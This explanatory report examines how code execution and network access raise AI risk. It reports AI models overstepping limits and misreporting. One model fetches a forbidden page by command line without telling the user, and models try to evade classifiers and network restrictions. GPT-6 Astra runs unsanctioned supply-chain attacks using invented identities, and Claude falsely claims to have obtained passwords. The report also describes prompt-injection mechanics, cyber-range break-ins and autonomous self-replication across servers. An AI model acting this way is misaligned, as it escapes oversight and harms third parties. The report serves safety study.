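Speed is another reason. Suppose a browsing agent submits a form every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, while a program sends a hundred requests a second, or 360,000 an hour. In a sealed sandbox, the program's speed applies only to the files inside. With only a browser, the agent can reach millions of sites, but only one at a time. The harm depends roughly on speed multiplied by the number of targets, so increasing both adds more harm than the two separate increases combined. Websites can reduce the effect by limiting how many requests they accept from one visitor.

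Repeated attempts help less than this arithmetic implies if they all fail for the same reason. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, gave agents a second attempt after a failure. Agents that first received a summary of the failed attempt and some targeted feedback improved. Without guidance, agents overwhelmingly failed the same tasks again, because they tended to repeat similar mistakes. In this test the evaluators supplied the information about what had gone wrong, but an agent on a live network can often get it from the machine it is dealing with, because the machine's replies and error messages go straight into the next turn of the loop. An offline agent also learns from errors, but only about the copies in its sandbox.

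### When the ability creates the connection

The formula treats code and network access as two switches that a developer sets separately. That may be wrong, because a model that programs well might obtain a connection it was never given. Let q be the probability that this happens in a system that is supposed to be offline. The harm to expect from "code only" is then a mixture:

R(supposedly offline) = (1 − q) × R(code) + q × R(both)

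With the earlier figures and a q of 10%, the measured offline harm is 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 instead of 3. The measured interaction falls from 14 to 12.3, even though the developer's position has got worse. A leaky sandbox therefore makes a connection look less important than it is, because some of the harm the connection causes is counted as offline harm.

A realistic q for a single run would be far smaller, but developers run their agents many times. If an offline run gains access with probability 1 in 100,000, a million independent runs produce ten cases on average, and the chance of no cases is about 1 in 22,000.

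Real runs share a model and often a sandbox, so they are not independent. Suppose one sandbox design in a thousand has a flaw, and an agent finds and uses the flaw in one run out of a hundred. The overall probability is still 1 in 100,000, and the average over a million runs is still ten cases. But a developer who performs all million runs in a single design will almost certainly see no cases, and has one chance in a thousand of seeing about ten thousand. A clean record from that one design offers little reassurance once the developer changes the sandbox or switches to a model that is better at finding flaws.

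The system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published in July 2026, gives some evidence of how often models try to get round restrictions. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to evade safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (individual responses). That figure covers both kinds of attempt together, and Anthropic did not report how often they succeeded. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean close to a hundred attempts per million completions.

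In one case, an intermediate version of Opus 5 tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exploited during training. The attempt failed only because this sandbox did not have the same flaw. In another case, a near-final version could not open a web page with its approved browsing tool, so it fetched the page with a command-line program, which its instructions plainly prohibited, and did not tell the user. Being able to run commands gave the model a kind of network access that the developer had tried to rule out.

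Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, and the model was pursuing some version of a user's goal when it broke these rules. The previous section's account of reinforcement learning would predict this, since a restriction is one more obstacle to finishing a task. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that filtering a model's output does not contain an agent that already has somewhere to run programs. One of its cases is the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

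### Prompt injection

An agent with good intentions can also do harm if somebody else takes control of it. Prompt injection is the best-studied way to do this, and it depends on the combination of code and a network connection more clearly than any other mechanism does. The connection brings in hostile text, and the agent's tools let it act on that text.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, traces the weakness to how language models receive their input (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). The user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom. If a supplier's page contains a line telling AI agents to email the shop's customer list to a stranger, the shop's agent may do it.

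The risk differs across the four cases. A chatbot with neither code nor network access encounters the instruction only if someone pastes it in, and can then do no more than write a strange answer. A sealed coding agent might encounter hostile text in a file, but it can't send the list out. An agent that can only read web pages encounters such text often and may produce a misleading summary. An agent that reads the page and can also run programs or send messages could carry out the instruction.

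Security researchers at Forcepoint made the same distinction in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rating a browser AI that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target. The ratings are professional judgements, not measurements.

Hostile text of this kind already exists on the open web. According to Help Net Security, Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some of the text was harmless, such as a request to "tweet like a bird". Other pages contained commands to delete a user's files, and Forcepoint found one with complete instructions for making a PayPal payment. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

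### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares models on the security firm Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, which gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
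| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

These are a developer's own figures about itself and its rivals, but later independent results for the best models are similar. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of the firm's safety tests on new models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

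The success rate of a single attempt against Opus 5 was 0.2%, so an agent that met a thousand attacks of the tested strength would obey about two of them. How quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on whether they are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an older model fell to one strong attack 4.7% of the time, to ten attempts 33.6% of the time and to a hundred 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and over 99%. The model evidently resists repeated attacks in some situations and gives way early in others, so a model with a low average rate can still have a weak spot that fails almost every time.

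An agent's risk of being hijacked depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card, 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. This counts against the idea that code tools make an agent easier to hijack. But expected harm is the probability of a hijack multiplied by the damage that follows, and code could increase the damage even if the probability stays low.

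Defences have improved quickly. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, with both models using extended thinking. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5, so more capable models are not always safer. In Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

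Even with a score of zero, the true failure rate may still be above zero. Under what statisticians call the "rule of three", if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 129 trials, the limit is 2.3%. This limit applies only if the test attacks are a fair sample of the ones an agent will meet.

Research from late 2026 gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They used two automated tools to generate successful attacks on a small model, one producing 7,132 and the other 4,282, then retrained the model separately on each collection. At worst, new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection,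 and in 11 against the other. The researchers concluded that the tools had partly been rewording the same few tricks. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because they were weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A developer's count of defeated attacks, even if it runs into the thousands, may therefore cover far fewer kinds of attack.

### Rules about combinations

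Since no one can guarantee that an agent will ignore hostile text, some security advice concentrates on what the agent could do if it obeyed. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known example. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

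The theft needs each of them, so its probability is a product:

P(theft) = P(hostile text arrives) × P(agent obeys) × P(private data is in reach) × P(there is a way out)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. To use an invented figure, suppose hostile text turns up in one task out of a thousand. If the agent obeys it 0.2% of the time and the last two factors equal 1, a theft occurs once in 500,000 tasks, or twice a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day. Better training makes the second factor smaller, but removing the data or the way out makes the whole product zero. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He notes that vendors fixed almost all of the examples of data theft he had collected, usually by closing the way out. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach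 works* gives similar reasoning for an agent that browses, runs code and handles a user's files. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses the agent can contact.

An email assistant that has never run a program can have all three ingredients of the trifecta, and a network connection supplies two of them by itself, so a ban on code would leave this danger in place. Code does make it harder to stop an agent from sending data out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot monitor what happens once that command launches another program. Opus 5 got around a rule about its browsing tool in much the same way when it fetched the forbidden page from the command line.

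Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within a session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] the ability to change state or communicate externally. "Change state" includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers more than data theft. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run under human supervision or some other reliable check.

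Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer can remove [A] by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or remove [B] by keeping it away from real private data. The developer can also restrict [C] by having the user approve each message to an unfamiliar address. For a coding agent that works on a company's live systems, Meta would remove [A] by admitting only material from trusted authors, so the agent could not read the open web while it works. An agent's properties may also change during a task. For example, it could research a problem online, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it enters internal systems.

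Willison admired the rule but described a gap in it in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs [A] and the power to change state [C] as safe, and he pointed out that this pair can do harm without private data [B]. A coding agent with full internet access and no secrets has [A] and [C] but not [B], so it satisfies the rule despite having the combination that worries safety researchers. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents that make mistakes, have excessive privileges or help attackers. Neither Willison nor Meta addresses a model that misbehaves without outside prompting, for instance because it learned in training to get round obstacles.

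### Permissions may matter more than code

Some of the harm attributed to code may come from an agent's permissions. An agent with no programming tools can empty a bank account if it has the password and a payment form, while a brilliant programmer on a blank machine with no accounts has no existing access to use. NVIDIA observes that coding agents typically run with the same permissions as their user, so what they can do often depends on an employee's access rather than the model's skill.

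*WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) shows how much authorisation can matter on its own. It presents an agent that manages wireless networks, in which one component checks whether incoming information is trustworthy and another decides whether an action may go ahead. With both in place, the rate of unsafe changes was 0.078. Removing either one raised it to about 0.69, although the agent still had the same kind of job. Strict checks also had a drawback, because a version that relied on the monitor alone made only a quarter of the safe changes it should have.

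Under this objection, the size of the interaction also depends on a third factor, permissions. If the system with both code and a network had no useful credentials, its invented score might be 8 instead of 20, and the interaction would fall from 14 to 2. A developer could get much of the benefit of disconnecting the agent by giving it fewer credentials. But an agent's access also depends partly on its ability. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 that had accidentally lost its login guessed common passwords and eventually found another way in that someone had left open.

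### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the same model on the same tasks in all four cases and measured the harm. Existing comparisons change either one factor or several at once. *NetAgent* removed code execution but not the network, and the tests of Opus 4.6 compared settings that differ in many ways.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) came closer, but ran into a problem that any such experiment would face. Its researchers gave agents internet access in a pilot study on SAT, a standard class of logic problems. The agents did well, but it was nearly impossible to keep them from picking up information about the withheld test problems, which are in a public database. The researchers then disabled the agents' search tool and told them not to use the internet, but later judged that full isolation would have been more robust. They did not compare scores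 with and without a connection, and such a comparison would have been hard to interpret because part of the difference would have come from leaked answers.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) proposes a better design, which holds the task, the network and the model fixed and changes only the interface through which an agent controls network equipment, from a raw command line to a structured request. Researchers could adapt this to the four cases by using a replica of the internet and giving every version the same credentials. *ANI-Gamut* uses the rule of three to decide how many runs it needs. By the same calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure in each case where the rate matters. A few thousand runs would be enough to compare everyday harms such as leaked files and unwanted purchases, but they would reveal very little about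 the rare, large harms that motivated the original rule. An experiment on the real internet would also risk causing those harms.

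## Breaking into computer systems

People who break into computers do much of the same work as people who write software. They read other people's code, look for a mistake, write a program to exploit it, and start again on the next machine. Training a model to repair programs therefore gives it much of what an attacker needs. Researchers can test this danger fairly directly by letting a model attack a simulated network.

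### An attack as a programming job

Suppose the online shop has a page where customers look up their past orders. The page checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that visitor, so any customer can read a stranger's address. A programmer repairing the page and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice the missing check first. The programmer then writes a test that tries to read another customer's order, which should fail once the page is repaired, and an attacker would write nearly the same program to read those orders.

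A larger attack strings together many tasks like this, and some of them need no connection to the victim.

| Stage | Ordinary programming skill | Live network needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the target's software | Understanding unfamiliar code | No, if the attacker has a copy |
| Finding a flaw | Debugging | No |
| Writing a program that uses the flaw | Writing and testing code | No, if the attacker can build a replica |
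| Finding machines that have the flaw | Collecting and sorting data | Yes |
| Getting in | Running a program and repairing it when it fails | Yes |
| Moving on to other machines | Working out how systems fit together | Yes |
| Stealing data or disrupting services | Automating routine tasks | Yes |

Anyone can download a lot of widely used software, so a model in a sealed sandbox could do the first three stages, which often take the most skill. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, the model built a program that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. Building such a program requires a copy of the browser but no access to a victim's computer. The result helped persuade OpenAI that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk, a level explained in "Limiting the ability to code".

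Cutting off a model's internet access prevents it from carrying out the later stages of a break-in by itself. This does much less to stop a human attacker, who can take the finished program out of the sandbox and run it on a computer that is online.

### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on the later stages with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next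 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it scored 6 out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

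Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur about 37% of the time. The success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

A long chain of steps also magnifies small gains. If every step had the same independent probability p of success, then:

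P(finishing) = p³²

A 30% chance of finishing corresponds to a success rate per step, p, of 96.3%, and a 60% chance to 98.4%. To finish twice as often, the model would only have to reduce its failures from 3.7% of steps to 1.6%. This is a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but it helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to easy within months.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

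### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, helped review the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

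In results AISI published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

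Besides running familiar tools, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this in any earlier range. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models also worked without internet access. They could reach only the simulated company, so they couldn't look anything up online. A developer who cuts off the internet to keep models like these from learning hacking techniques would gain little.

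A mistake in the set-up made the task easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They still had no login, but the test does not show that they could have got in from the internet. Help Net Security lists other things that AISI left out:

- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI that responded to an attack.
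- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The company had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems.
- AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse.

The missing clutter could have made the range harder to break into than a real network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

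The missing safeguards matter as long as attackers have to use a developer's service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Haigh expects such models to reach Astra's level during 2027, because AISI finds that they trail the leading models by four to six months.

Tests on individual products are less alarming, and show that a perfect record on one simulated company doesn't carry over to every target. In FrontierCyber, a benchmark run by the security company Irregular, a model may have to find a new flaw or use a known one in a realistic system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and failed all the "elite" ones. Astra also found several zero-days, flaws unknown to a product's maker, in widely used software.

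### How quickly the skill is growing

To follow progress over time, AISI uses a collection of smaller, self-contained tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the institute's test conditions, the horizon was 16 minutes. If horizons double every d months, then after t months:

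horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time, d, at 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, but GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview looks like a real jump on both AISI's and Epoch's measures.

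The trend up to February is fairly solid, since the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Data on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which fits the view that attacking computers is largely a programming skill.

This measure is becoming less useful for later models, because AISI's collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It was limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas the institute allowed up to 100 million in its ranges. The institute also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Newer models' horizons could be much longer than these tasks can measure, but none of the tasks tests a model against someone trying to stop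 it.

### An attack that nobody requested

In all these tests, the evaluators told the model to attack. AISI also tested whether models would exceed their instructions, and published the results in September 2026. It gave models a simulated security test with limits on which systems they could touch, then checked for supply-chain attacks on software outside those limits. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people will install, such as the library that the shop's agent downloads for its tests.

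GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The attack required programming and access to a network, which was simulated, because Astra had to write the code and persuade people to accept it.

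Some of the increase may come from skill, since a less capable model could attempt the same attack and fail. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the two older models.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. The vague reply could excuse some of the attacks. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

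No live system was at risk in these runs, and AISI had switched off the safeguard classifiers, separate detectors that normally block this kind of activity. AISI's main concern about its results was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that believes nothing is real might do things it would otherwise avoid, or it might behave better because it suspects a test, so the true rate could be lower or higher than 29.2%. AISI thinks Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation. "What coding agents did on the live internet in 2026" covers the cases where agents acted without permission on real networks.

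### What criminals and spies have done

People were using AI models in real attacks well before Mythos Preview or Astra existed. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises several cases from Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse of its Claude models. One criminal used Claude's coding agent to steal data and extort money, and let it decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Another, who had little technical skill, used Claude to build ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay) and sold it as a service. The extortionist needed an agent that could act on a network, while the ransomware seller mainly needed code, because his customers could supply the access to victims.

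That November, Anthropic described a more ambitious operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

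The attackers chose the targets and built the software that connected Claude to ordinary security tools. They got around its safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security company and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found and tested flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

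Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Some complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Without them, nobody outside the company could confirm who was behind the campaign or how far it extended. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does.

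The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent that sends thousands of requests will account for nearly all the actions in a campaign even if people make every important decision. AISI's later results make it much more believable that a model could do this work, although they can't confirm what happened in 2025. By the time of the Zero Energy test, models needed no human decisions from the start of the simulated attack to the end.

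### From one break-in to large-scale harm

A break-in usually harms one organisation. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to hit a large number of organisations at once, or disable something that millions of people depend on.

An attacker can hit many targets by repeating the attack. A thousand attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $168,000 at the median price of a Zero Energy run. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale, without changing their aims. More espionage and extortion would be expensive, but attackers would still harm victims one at a time.

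Self-spreading software, known as a worm, works differently, because each infected machine attacks others. A worm need not contain any AI. A model could write one offline, and the worm would use the network only after somebody had released it. Its early growth depends on the average number of machines that each infected machine infects in turn:

R = machines contacted per hour × share that are vulnerable × hours before someone removes the worm

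Suppose an infected machine contacts 2 others an hour, 5% of machines have the flaw, and the worm survives for 24 hours on each. Each infected machine then infects an average of 2.4 others (R = 2.4), and the tenth round of infections would add about 6,300 machines. If owners patch the flaw until only 1% of machines have it, R falls to 0.48 and the outbreak dies out. If 5% still have the flaw but the worm is removed after 8 hours, R is 0.8 and the outbreak would also die out, after infecting about five machines in total.

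Two outbreaks in 2017 show how much these numbers depend on ordinary maintenance. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It slowed within a day, after a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran. NotPetya entered computers through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which made it a supply-chain attack as well as a worm. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. People carried out both attacks without AI models, so the worry is that such models will give many more people the same ability.

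Software makers can't patch a flaw they don't know about, so a model that finds zero-days could increase the vulnerable share in the formula. Irregular's results suggest that Astra can find them in widely used software. A model could also try to increase the third factor by making a worm harder to detect. The AISI simulations provide no evidence on that, because none of them included a security team for a model to evade.

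Infrastructure is the other route, because a single victim may be enough. The NCSC considers it likely in its annual report that AI-powered attacks, probably from Russia, China or other hostile states, will repeatedly hit British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Energy companies are a particular concern because some of their old control systems were never meant to go online. Mythos Preview succeeded at Cooling Tower, but an attacker who gets into a real plant's computers must still understand its equipment, and the operators may be able to run the plant by hand.

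In late 2026, an attack that Engadget calls AI-powered took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. That label doesn't show how much of the work a model did. Such an outage is serious for people who depend on benefits, but it is far from a catastrophe.

### How far ordinary defences can hold

The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Passkeys (logins with no password to steal), prompt patching and taking unnecessary systems offline make all four harder, whether the attacker is a person or a model. Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new.

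Detection should also help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted over 15 hours, and it spent much of that time experimenting on the company's systems, so an alert security team would have had many chances to notice and isolate the affected machines. But a real attacker could start on a Friday night, and the fastest run took just over five hours.

The need for human work also slows attackers down. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had to choose targets, approve important steps and check the AI's output for false claims. A gang that uses AI to break into a hundred companies still has to negotiate a hundred ransoms and launder the money. This need hinders profit-seeking crime more than sabotage, since someone who only wants to destroy data has no ransom to negotiate.

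Defenders face bottlenecks too. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but many companies test a patch before they install it, and some old machines can't accept one. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and helped with 337 of them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that the agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks the following November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may come from victims learning to look for signs of AI. If the attacks themselves are increasing at anything like that rate, there could be too few people to investigate and repair the damage well before any single attack becomes a catastrophe.

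## Copying itself and improving itself

A developer can stop a misbehaving agent by switching off the computers it runs on, but this no longer works once copies of the model are running on machines the developer doesn't control. People could also lose control without any copy leaving the laboratory, if AI systems improved one another faster than anyone could test the results.

Autonomous replication, in which a model obtains computers and runs copies of itself on them without human help, requires code execution and a network. Recursive self-improvement requires coding ability, a lot of computing power and many experiments, all of which a laboratory can supply without an outside connection. A restriction that prevents one can therefore fail to prevent the other.

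### What a working copy requires

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's parameters, the program that surrounds the model and the software needed to run both. To keep such a copy going, an agent has to do up to five things:

1. Obtain computers, by renting them or breaking into them.
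2. Obtain the model's parameters. Anyone can download those of an open-weight model, but a proprietary model would have to steal its own from its developer.
3. Install the copy and check that it works.
4. Pay for the computers, unless they are stolen.
5. Persist, which means keeping the copy running when somebody restarts the machine or tries to clean it.

A person could do some of this by clicking through a cloud company's website, but installing and maintaining a model mostly involves running commands and fixing whatever fails.

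### Testing the steps one at a time

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI released in 2025, tests these steps separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's parameters, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. Some require an agent to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families by pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 7% chance of success per attempt to reach 50%, so pass@10 is a better measure of what a model can occasionally do than of what it does reliably.

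The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks average success rates on 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install themselves on the computers and to keep their access.

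AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and the models would really have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The rise from 5% to 60% also covers all kinds of steps together, so it doesn't show whether the models had become good enough at their weakest step for the others to matter.

### Testing the whole sequence

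In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a test in which they instructed an agent to break into a server and install a working model there, as one continuous task (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each server ran a small website with one deliberate flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

The table shows how far three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus got, leaving out the runs in which the model refused the task.

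| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Parameters copied to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Copy started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers queries | 6% | 16% | 81% |

All three models could break in. Nearly all the progress was in the steps after the break-in, the routine technical work of moving files and getting software to run. AISI had found this work to be the weak point in summer 2025, but in Palisade's set-up that weakness had largely disappeared by February 2026.

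The researchers had the Claude models install Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, instead of copies of themselves, because the Claude models' parameters stay on the developer's computers. Qwen3.5 installed a copy of itself in 19% of the runs it did not refuse. A smaller relative, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI models use, and succeeded in 33%, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

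Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. Each copy had to find and exploit a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers then ended it.

That demonstration showed what can happen but did not measure how often it does. In the repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen3.5, the success rate was 19% at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The servers had no defences, their websites stored login details that real websites rarely expose, and the agent knew each target's address in advance. Every target also had a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside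 the laboratory.

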